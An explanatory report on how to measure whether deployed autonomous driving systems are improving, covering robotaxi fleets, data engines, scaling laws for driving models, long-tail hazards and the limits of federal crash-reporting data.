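# How fast deployed perception and planning systems improve: measuring it and judging what it shows

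## Which systems are meant and how they are updated

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Several companies run fleets of them and update the software while the cars are in service. Suppose one fleet receives several updates in a year. Measuring how much the updates reduced its errors, if at all, is difficult because the company has probably also bought more cars, entered new cities and let its cars onto roads they used to avoid. Any of these changes can affect the number of errors even if the software stays the same.

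Robotaxis, automatic brakes, programs that read medical images, and working robots all use learned models to interpret what their sensors record. Some only interpret, such as a program that marks a suspicious patch on a scan and leaves the decision to a doctor. Others also act on what they detect, which an automatic brake does rarely and a driverless car does constantly.

### Perception and planning in one left turn

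When a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic, its cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) produce a stream of images and range measurements. *Perception* is the part of the system that turns this stream into a description of the surroundings: a van 60 yards off and approaching at 35 miles an hour, a cyclist beside it, a pedestrian at the kerb of the street the car is about to enter, and a green light with no arrow. *Planning* uses that description to predict what the others will do (the van will keep going, the pedestrian may step off), compare possible paths and speeds for the car, and choose among them. In this case, the plan is to let the van pass, turn, and stop short of the crossing if the pedestrian walks. The system repeats this cycle many times a second, so it can change the plan halfway through the turn if the pedestrian hesitates.

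Either part can fail on its own. If the van hides the cyclist and perception reports an empty lane, a sensible plan still ends in a collision. Planning can also misjudge the gap in front of the van when perception has placed everyone correctly, and better sensors would not have helped in that case. Many engineers list prediction as a separate part, but this report includes it under planning for convenience.

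Learned models reached these parts at different times. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, dates the first big gain to about 2012 in the interview *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024). That was when convolutional neural networks, a design suited to images, made it much easier to detect and classify objects. Waymo tried to extend them beyond perception, with limited success. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came around 2017 and proved useful for predicting what people will do and for choosing the car's own path. Dolgov's explanation is that a series of movements resembles a sentence, in that each step follows closely on the last but the whole scene also matters.

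Developers can connect the parts in more than one way. With *separate modules*, perception passes planning a defined description, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. An engineer can inspect that list after an incident to see where the error arose, but the planner never receives anything the list omits, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. In an *end-to-end* system, one network runs from sensor data to a path, or straight to steering and braking, and training adjusts all of it together. Dolgov rejects the choice between the two. He says developers usually build an end-to-end model in stages and then train through the whole chain, which quickly produces an impressive demonstration or a good driver-assistance system. Removing the driver, he says, takes much more: realistic simulation, evaluation, and safeguards around a model that can hallucinate or plan badly in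 three dimensions. Waymo has an obvious interest in the view that newcomers still have the hardest work ahead of them, but his point is a reason to distrust demonstrations as evidence of a low error rate.

### What "learned" means, and when the software changes

A *learned* model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand. Training runs the model on examples, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the settings to reduce the difference. This happens on large computers, away from the road. Dolgov reports that Waymo does better by training a huge model and then *distilling* it than by training a small model from the start. Distilling means training a smaller model, which fits on the car's computer, to reproduce the large model's outputs.

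Most models don't change after they are deployed. A car that handles a strange set of roadworks badly on Monday runs the same model on Tuesday. A recording of the roadworks may become training data for a later version, and the car's behaviour changes when that version is installed.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a series of separate deployment decisions, though its opening description of the company's driver as "constantly learning" can obscure this. Each safety-relevant software update, new area and new vehicle model must pass a review against twelve acceptance criteria before deployment. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests in more detail. Engineers run a candidate version in simulation through traffic conflicts chosen for the intended area, score every run for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the totals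 with the acceptance criteria. They also compare simulated results with test-track runs of the same software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a field programme that continues monitoring after release, gathering information about possible safety problems from the road, employees, riders and the public.

The obvious way to measure improvement is to compare the *failure rates* of different releases. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by *exposure*, the amount of use, and for cars it is usually given as incidents per million miles. Waymo's public safety page mostly pools the crashes of all its releases. The company explains that crashes are rare, so dividing the miles into small portions would leave too few crashes in each to tell a real difference from luck. It also says that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has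 grown so much. The pooled rate is therefore a fair guide to recent performance, but a poor one to whether performance has improved.

### Who is driving

*Driver assistance*, such as automatic braking or lane keeping, helps a human who is driving. In *supervised driving*, the software drives while a human in the driver's seat watches and must take over when needed. A *driverless* service has no human driver in the car and no one steering it remotely.

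SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Up to Level 2, the human is responsible at all times, even while software steers and brakes. At Level 3, the software drives under set conditions and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human within a limited set of conditions, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Waymo's driverless service falls under Level 4. The levels describe how responsibility is divided and don't measure how often a system fails.

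Miles with and without a supervising human are hard to compare. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, says that its trained drivers may take over at any time and are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. The drivers therefore handle some of the situations that would test the software most. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* similarly says that a smooth ride in one of Tesla's California robotaxis, all of which have safety drivers at the wheel, does not necessarily predict how the vehicle would perform without one. The article also discounts an equally smooth ride with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because the trip had to end at one of a dozen or so destinations that Zoox had picked.

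### Where the car may drive

That objection to Zoox's routes concerns the *operating domain*, the conditions in which a system is allowed to work. California's regulations define it by geographic area, road type, speed range, weather, daylight and similar constraints. Waymo's approved domain in the state covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at every speed limit, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A car that meets conditions outside its domain should bring itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling over somewhere safe.

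The domain a system drives in can shrink or grow while the domain it is approved for stays the same. Waymo had approval for freeways throughout 2026, but it stopped using them for more than two months and returned only at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Software can also widen a domain. Waymo (2023) announced a release that let its cars drive in heavier fog than before. More often, the visible change is a larger service area. Lambert (2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week.

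### Help from a distance

In *remote assistance*, a driverless car requests help from a distant human when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. The human looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or proposes a lane. The car keeps control and can reject the suggestion. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told the US Senate it has not used remote driving to perform driving tasks. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that one US-based team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

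Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* reports only about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Requests for help are still routine. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe, not how they are labeled. He is surely right when it comes to measuring progress, since the failure rate on the road depends on both and could fall because the assistants got better. Senator Markey's office takes a similar line on regulation in its *Remote Assistance Investigation Report*, which calls for far stricter safeguards for remote assistance when there is no human backup in the car.

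The labels matter for counting miles, because a mile that someone steers remotely is not driverless, even if the driver's seat is empty. A new Californian law, which takes effect in July 2028, separates remote operators, who can drive a car, from assistants, who only advise it. Tesla has said that it has remote operators, while Waymo uses assistants, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

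### The fleets of late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. By its own count, it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, which it calls rider-only miles, by the end of June 2026. By October it had 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) first reported that the company plans to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, partly with $5 billion of new debt. Ramirez's Reuters summary, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

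Waymo discloses little about how many cars it has in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites September figures from Bloomberg of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in some of the newest cities. Phoenix had the largest service area of the three, at more than 900 square kilometres, but less than half as many cars as San Francisco.

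The other American operators are well behind. Zoox had carried more than half a million people by July 2026, on free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that federal regulators then cleared Zoox to charge for rides once it has state and local approval, but limited it to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. Tesla is expanding a driverless service while keeping safety drivers in California. Outside the United States, the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also carry paying passengers.

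### Better software, a bigger fleet, a wider domain

Growth of a service or widening of its domain is not evidence that the software makes fewer errors per mile, though news reports tend to present all of these changes as the same kind of progress. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in under two years, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, and seven of its ten cities at that point had been added within the last year. The rise in rides is growth of the service, and the new cities widen the domain.

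A service can grow tenfold without its failure rate changing. For example, a fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles has 2 such crashes a month if it drives 1 million miles a month, and 20 if it drives 10 million. Waymo warns that someone who counts crashes and ignores miles may see a deterioration while the rate is falling.

Widening the domain causes a subtler problem because it changes the *driving mix*, the shares of a fleet's miles in each city, road type and condition. If the imaginary fleet has 1 incident per million miles on quiet streets and 4 in dense districts, and does 80% of its driving on quiet streets, its overall rate is 1.6. A new release then cuts both rates by 20%, to 0.8 and 3.2, but in the same year the company expands until half the fleet's miles are in dense districts. The overall rate rises by 25%, to 2.0, even though the software has improved on both kinds of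 street.

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, on Hubbard's figures for California, Waymo's rides fell by 3% while its miles rose by 18%, and most of the extra miles were driven with nobody aboard. The area covered by its filing grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, though this measures where Waymo reports, not where its cars carried people. Remote-assistance stops per mile stayed flat, and reported collisions fell from 291 to 201. Empty miles alone cannot explain that fall, since collisions per ride also dropped. A better release, the weeks without freeways, or a shift towards easier streets might explain it, but the quarterly totals cannot separate these causes.

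## How driving experience is turned into fewer errors

Between releases, developers improve a driving system mainly by finding situations it handled badly and training the next version on them. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* describes one such situation at Tesla, a bicycle mounted on a car. People recognise the bicycle as luggage, but Tesla's network had to learn to tell a mounted bicycle from one on the road. Fixing this took several steps, each of which can stall.

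### From a flagged event to a new release

The process starts when a person or a program flags a stretch of driving for review. In a car with a human driver, engineers can use *shadow mode*, in which a network runs in the background and makes predictions without controlling the car. NVIDIA describes Tesla's use of this method. If the network and the driver disagree, one of them was probably wrong. A driverless car has no human driver to compare against, so Waymo (2026) uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to detect undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. The robotaxi developer Motional labels its recordings again after the drive with a separate offline system. According to Motional's *Technically Speaking Scenario Mining*, every object that the car missed but the offline system found goes into a training set.

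None of these methods can find errors that leave no trace. For example, if a car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, the offline system misses her too, and she happens to stay on the kerb, nobody will look at the recording.

Once an event is flagged, people or programs label what the recording shows. Tesla's labellers sorted the bicycle images into ordinary bicycles, bicycles behind cars, bicycles on roofs, and none of these. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that the dataset for one Tesla release in 2021 contained six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second videos, or 6,000 per video. That volume gives developers good reason to automate the work. *AIDE* describes a system in which models trained on both images and text find a detector's errors, choose and label new examples, and generate scenes to test the repair. However, an automatic labeller can repeat one mistake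 thousands of times before anyone notices.

A model rarely improves much from a single recording, so engineers look for similar cases. Tesla, for example, had its cars search for more examples of bicycles on or near cars. This works for things the fleet encounters every week. But a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month meets a once-in-100-million-miles hazard only about once every ten months, so a search for more examples will usually find nothing.

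Simulation can supply the missing examples. In the interview by George and Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive describes turning one event into thousands or tens of thousands of variations. Waymo (2026), introducing its World Model, shows a simulation that follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then continues with camera and lidar images it generates. Such simulations need to be *closed-loop*, meaning the surrounding traffic reacts when the simulated car brakes or swerves.

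This step works only if the simulator is realistic. Dolgov wants realistic sensor images and realistic behaviour from pedestrians and drivers, and he wants to know how often each simulated event happens in real traffic. Without that frequency, engineers cannot tell whether they are training for a real danger. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, handle the frequencies with importance sampling. They make dangerous events much more common in simulated traffic, then weight the results to reflect how rare those events really are. This gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate if the traffic model is right.

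There is little public evidence of how realistic driving simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi scores its simulator's realism at 99.7%, using its own method of comparing how the same system drives in simulation and on the road. Waymo also relies on internal benchmarks for its claim to have the most realistic simulator so far.

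The next step is to retrain the driving model. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary of Waymo's publications, describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model improves by trial and error in the simulator, a method called *reinforcement learning*. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives for training. Both loops adjust settings that the model uses in every situation, so fixing one error can cause others. For example, a network that has learned to ignore bicycles on racks might react more slowly to a cyclist riding close behind a car. Engineers therefore have to test the retrained model on old cases as well as the new one.

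The candidate version then goes through the tests and the release review, while the fleet keeps driving on the old version. Common faults are easy to check. If a fault is so rare that the only examples are simulated, a pass mostly shows that the new version can handle the simulated fault. A release may take several rounds. Tesla's 2021 dataset went through the shadow-mode loop seven times.

### How error falls with more data

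Researchers describe the return on all this data with a *scaling law*:

E = E0 + kD^(−a)

In the formula E = E0 + kD^(-a), E is the error, D is the amount of training data, and E0 is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the reducible error. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as data is added. To halve the reducible error, a developer must multiply the data by 2^(1/a), which is 4 times at a = 0.5, about 10 times at 0.3 and about 1,000 times at 0.1. Small differences in a therefore matter more than almost anything else in the formula, at least until the error approaches E0.

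Waymo has published the largest study of this kind for planning. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million *parameters*, the adjustable settings of a network. Each model received five seconds of recorded movement and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. The input was a finished description of the surroundings, so the study offers little evidence about perception. Because it used no driverless miles, it also doesn't test how much a robotaxi fleet learns from its own service.

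For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers looked for the model size with the lowest *loss*. Loss is the number that training reduces, and here it was high when a model had given a low probability to what road users actually did next. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best amount of data as C^0.44, where C is the computation spent on training. With ten times the budget, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as much data. These exponents describe how to divide a budget and are different from a in the formula above. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same budget, which makes them easier to run in a car.

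As computation increased, the loss fell along a power law towards a constant, and it was already levelling off. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this floor comes from the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the sparse description of each scene, all of which a developer could improve. It might instead reflect the unpredictability of people in traffic. They also found that ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of human driving in Waymo's own car. That is encouraging for a fleet surrounded by other drivers, although all the observations came from Waymo's cars.

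Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did a comparable study at NVIDIA with a system that predicted a path from camera images. They trained it on datasets from 16 to 8,192 hours and measured the distance between its predicted position after three seconds and the human driver's actual position. The fitted curve had an exponent of 0.396, so it takes about six times the data to halve the reducible error, which is the error above the curve's floor. Little of that error was left at 8,192 hours. If the error at 16 hours is 1, the floor is 0.543 and the error at 8,192 hours is about 0.58. A further 1% improvement would take some 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000, because 5% of the total error is three-quarters of what remains above the floor. These forecasts are probably optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets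 had predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a lower exponent, 0.188, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using a formula without a floor. The researchers, some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used up to 4 million recorded driving clips. At that exponent, doubling the data reduces the average error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

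Their most useful result concerns two scenarios that the system handled badly. Doubling the number of clips of one scenario, while keeping the total constant, reduced the error in that scenario by 9.7% to 16.9%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen clips thus reduced error in a hard scenario about as much as doubling the entire collection reduced the average error. Dolgov likewise says that counting miles or hours is not enough, because the data must cover the rare cases. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure that fits a separate scaling law to each category of data and keeps adding data from the category with the largest predicted gain. This method beat other ways of choosing data on a score for rule-abiding driving, with up to 80% less data.

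Another recent result suggests that developers can get more out of the data they have. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving video. Repeated passes over the same 5,500 hours worked like fresh data, and a law fitted to small models predicted the loss of a model eight times larger to within 3.6%. The forecast is impressive, but a model that generates more accurate video is not necessarily a safer driver.

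### Why better prediction need not mean fewer crashes

Loss is an average over mostly uneventful driving. In NVIDIA's data, the car was just keeping its lane 91.8% of the time. Suppose one scene in a thousand is dangerous, and a model's error is 1 in ordinary scenes and 5 in dangerous ones. If a new version lowers the error to 0.9 in ordinary scenes and raises it to 7.5 in dangerous ones, the average error falls by almost 10%, even though the car is probably less safe. Many error measures also don't depend on the direction of the error, so driving half a metre too far from a cyclist counts the same as driving half a metre too close.

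Prediction tests are also limited because they usually start from positions that a human driver reached. Once the model is driving, its small mistakes take it to positions that are rare in the training data, such as halfway over a lane marking, where it makes larger mistakes. Researchers call this *covariate shift*. Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a simulator on two motorway routes with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance increased until the models had 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at around 1 km, although prediction kept improving up to 8,192 hours. A larger planning network didn't help. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises their NVIDIA study as showing steady gains in simulated driving too, but they report no such gains beyond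 256 hours.

Zheng and colleagues similarly found that their simulated car's safety scores rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips, while the prediction error kept falling along its power law.

By contrast, when Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested their models in simulation, the number of failed runs fell along much the same curve as the loss. They suggest that earlier studies missed the connection by comparing models with different designs, whereas the Waymo models differed only in scale. This can't be the whole explanation, since Naumann and colleagues mostly varied the amount of data and still hit a plateau. The definition of failure may also matter. A Waymo run failed if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The total could therefore fall because a model matched the human driver's progress more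 closely, even if it collided just as often.

Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their computing budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), nevertheless concludes that more data and computation can improve real-world performance. That may well be true, but the study did not test any of its models on the road.

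Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to use a driving model's internal signals to identify where the model predicted other vehicles would go. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring distant, irrelevant vehicles. In near-collisions, though, the signal for the vehicle that mattered appeared too late. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the model, its plan often became safer, so late prediction was at least part of the cause. These were small research models in a simplified simulator without traffic lights, and a commercial system may do better, but the results show that a good average score can hide the kind of error that leads to a crash.

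### The long tail

Averages conceal so much because failures in traffic have many different causes, most of them rare. This is the *long tail*. Imagine a fleet that fails whenever it meets one of the hazards in three classes:

- 10 common hazards, each met once in 1 million miles
- 1,000 uncommon hazards, each met once in 100 million miles
- 100,000 rare hazards, each met once in 10 billion miles

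Each class causes 10 failures per million miles, so the fleet starts at 30 failures per million miles. Suppose engineers permanently fix each hazard the first time a car meets it. If encounters happen at random, a hazard that occurs λ times per mile remains undiscovered after D miles with probability e^(−λD). The table gives the share of failures that remains.

| Miles driven | Common | Uncommon | Rare | All failures |
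|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% | 100% | 79% |
| 10 million | 0% | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| 100 million | 0% | 37% | 99% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 0% | 37% | 12% |

Repairs made during the fleet's first 10 million miles remove over a third of all failures. Removing another third takes 100 times as much driving, or 1 billion miles in total. Engineers make about 205 repairs in the first 10 million miles, and fixing the ten common hazards provides nearly all the benefit. By 1 billion miles they have made about 10,500 repairs, roughly 50 times as many.

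It is convenient to assume that each class causes an equal share of failures, but a true power law needs a slightly different tail. Suppose there are many classes, each 100 times rarer than the one before and responsible for a tenth as many failures. Clearing one more class then takes 100 times the miles and leaves a tenth of the failures, so the exponent a in the scaling law is 0.5. If each class instead causes half as many failures as the one before, a is only 0.15. The exponent depends on how heavy the tail is. Such a tail might explain why errors follow a power law in miles, but nobody has measured the tail of real traffic well enough to predict a.

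The optimistic assumption that engineers fix every hazard the first time a car encounters it has little effect on the estimate. If only half of all encounters led to a successful repair, 65% of failures would remain after 10 million miles instead of 63%. New hazards are a more serious problem. Cities change their road layouts, new kinds of vehicle appear, and a company that expands into another region exposes its cars to unfamiliar situations. If new hazards appear as fast as engineers remove old ones, the failure rate stops falling however many miles the fleet drives.

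The example is also pessimistic because it treats every hazard as a separate problem. A model that learns to give way to one strange vehicle may do the same for many others. Engineers rely on this when they use simulated variations to prepare for hazards that no car has met yet.

Liu and colleagues object to the emphasis on rare events. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should examine basic competence too. They are right about the testing, but the figure doesn't refute the existence of a long tail of rare situations. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes will too, and an unusual combination of ordinary things (a van, a low sun, a cyclist changing direction) would not count as an unusual road condition. The figure does suggest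 that a list of exotic hazards is a poor guide to the crashes a fleet will have.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes progress as a *march of nines*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Karpathy claims that every nine takes the same amount of work. He guesses that his team achieved two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

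If W is the work that one nine takes, the failure rate after an amount of work w is

E = E1 × 10^(−w/W)

where E1 is the rate at the start. This is exponential decline: equal amounts of effort remove equal *proportions* of the remaining failures. The tail model seems much less hopeful. With a power law in miles and no floor, a tenfold cut requires 10^(1/a) times the miles, which is 100 times at a = 0.5, about 2,000 times at 0.3 and 10 billion times at 0.1.

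Both can be true if work and miles are different things. Suppose the work needed for one nine also multiplies useful experience by 10^(1/a). At a = 0.5, each round of work would have to leave the company with 100 times as much useful experience as before. A larger fleet, better simulators and better searches for rare cases all contribute. Progress can then continue at a steady pace for as long as experience keeps multiplying at that rate.

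If a fleet's total miles double every year, the average distance between failures doubles every 1/a years under a power law with exponent a. That is two years at a = 0.5 and ten years at a = 0.1. Once the fleet stops growing, its total miles increase linearly, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes far longer than the last unless engineers find another source of experience.

How much failures fall as mileage grows depends heavily on the exponent, a. Waymo's driverless total rose from just over 15 million miles in August 2024 to 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, about 18 times as many. If its reducible failures followed a power law in those miles, they would have fallen by 76% at a = 0.5, 58% at 0.3 and 25% at 0.1. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo has published no such exponent for its fleet.

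Karpathy's rule is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement. The Technium's *The March of Nines* calls it workplace folklore and mentions a harsher version, in which each nine takes ten times the work of the one before. Under that version, total work grows about tenfold with every nine, so failures fall roughly in inverse proportion to effort, which is again a power law, this time with an exponent of 1.

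The essay estimates that Waymo, after 16 years and about $25 billion, needs at least another decade and another $25 billion before its cars can drive almost entirely without human helpers. For this estimate to fit the constant-work rule, Waymo must have about as many nines left to gain as it has already achieved, but the essay counts neither. The number of nines also depends on the unit. For example, one injury crash per million miles is six nines per mile but five per ten-mile trip.

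### Gradual gains and jumps from new designs

More data moves a system along its error curve, while a new *architecture*, the basic design of a network, can move it to a different curve by changing k, a or E0. Even enlarging a network of the same general type can have a big effect. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their image network with one about twice the size, the system needed only around 3,000 hours of data to reach the error that had previously taken 8,192. At that point, the larger network reduced error far more than another few thousand hours of driving would have.

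Dolgov says that after the boosts from convolutional networks and transformers, the early gains came easily and progress then slowed, with the hardest problems in what he calls the remaining 0.0001%. The Technium similarly argues that each additional nine of reliability requires a new method, not more of the same work. If so, reliability improves in steps, and the improvement looks like a smooth exponential only when viewed over a long period.

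Sudden improvements in the laboratory may reach the road gradually. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for green lights, and gradually moved away from them. A gradual change makes sense because a new architecture starts without the old one's record on the road. Even if it performs better on average, it may still fail in rare cases that engineers had already fixed in the old one.

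A jump in performance would be easiest to detect as a drop in failures right after a release, in a fleet that kept to the same roads. Crash totals that combine all releases, like most of Waymo's public figures, make such a drop look like a gradual decline. Fitting a smooth growth curve to yearly totals has the same effect.

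## Choosing what to count, and how many miles a comparison needs

To see whether failures drop after a release, an analyst first has to decide which failures to count. Minor failures are common enough to give large counts, but a drop in them may have little to do with safety. Deaths and serious injuries matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before anyone can tell whether their rate has changed.

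### Eight things to count

The table compares eight candidates, using Waymo's rates where they exist. Waymo publishes the rates for injuries and airbags, which cover its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The rates for remote help and reported collisions are rough because they come from dividing Hubbard's totals for California in the third quarter of 2026 by about 32 million miles. The death rate is for American drivers in 2013, which Kalra and Paddock used as their human benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

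| Failure | Incidents per million miles | Who reports it | What else can change the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-assistance request | about 5,000 | Operators, to California | How readily cars ask for help |
| Any reported collision | about 6 | Operators, to NHTSA and California | Reporting thresholds, repair costs |
| Injury crash | 0.67 | Operators, to NHTSA | Other drivers, empty cars |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | Operators, to NHTSA | Speeds, airbag design |
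| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | Operators; police classify the injury | Late or missing police reports |
| Death | 0.011 (human drivers) | Operators, to NHTSA | Seat belts, emergency care |
| Disengagement | no common rate | Testing companies, to California | Instructions to safety drivers |
| Traffic violation | unknown | Police, when they notice it | Enforcement |

A reported collision can be very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed the crashes that operators reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of the 736 genuine crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. The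 other 78% are a weak public measure of safety, but engineers have good reason to study them because a scraped bumper may still reveal a misjudged gap.

Injury crashes are a better measure, though their rate depends on more than the robotaxi. Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved was hurt, whoever was at fault. Its published totals imply about 183 such crashes, of which 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. If the cars behind Waymo's get better automatic brakes, some of those crashes will disappear without any change to Waymo's software. The rate can also fall if more of Waymo's cars drive empty, since they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo fairly replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by about as much as injury crashes, which is a reason to look at both measures.

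Waymo relies on police reports, obtained through public records requests, to count serious injuries. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the severity as unknown, so the latest serious-injury count can rise later without another crash. The count includes deaths, and Waymo gives no separate rate for them because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

The remaining measures depend heavily on company policy. A developer can halve its disengagements by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, and halve its remote-assistance requests by lowering the confidence level at which its cars proceed without help. Either change might make the driving more dangerous. Traffic violations are hard to count because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction at night leaves no public record. For a driverless fleet, crashes that cause an injury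 or deploy an airbag are probably the best compromise between frequency and relevance.

### The federal crash reports

Most American crash figures for automated vehicles depend on an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore isn't exempt from reporting just because the software handed control to a human at the last moment.

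Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing. Makers of Level 2 driver assistance don't have to report tow-aways or any less severe crash.

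Less severe crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report, and the 2025 amendment changed which ones count. Previously, damage of any value was enough. Now the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or it hit another vehicle or object. This mainly excludes low-damage crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi. The number of reports should therefore fall from June 2025 even if the cars drive exactly as before, and the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi hit something should rise. A chart that spans that date without adjusting for the new rule will show these shifts as if driving had changed.

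IIHS notes that before the amendment, companies had to log a crash if a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The text of the order suggests they still must if the scrape causes any damage, since only one vehicle is involved. IIHS also notes that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, which push more of their minor crashes over the $1,000 threshold. If a company switches to cheaper sensors, it may report fewer crashes for that reason alone.

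A larger defect is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns. Nobody can turn the counts into rates without another source, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS. The counts also depend on how well a company can monitor its cars. Some makers of driver assistance learn about a crash only if the owner contacts them, and a maker that adds a data connection to its cars will report more crashes even if the cars crash no more often.

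The same crash can appear several times. IIHS removed hundreds of redundant records. It then removed about a quarter of those left because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no crash had taken place. Under the 2025 amendment, one company's report is enough in most cases.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reports a plan to make it permanent, but says it expires in April 2026, which conflicts with the order's wording. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*).

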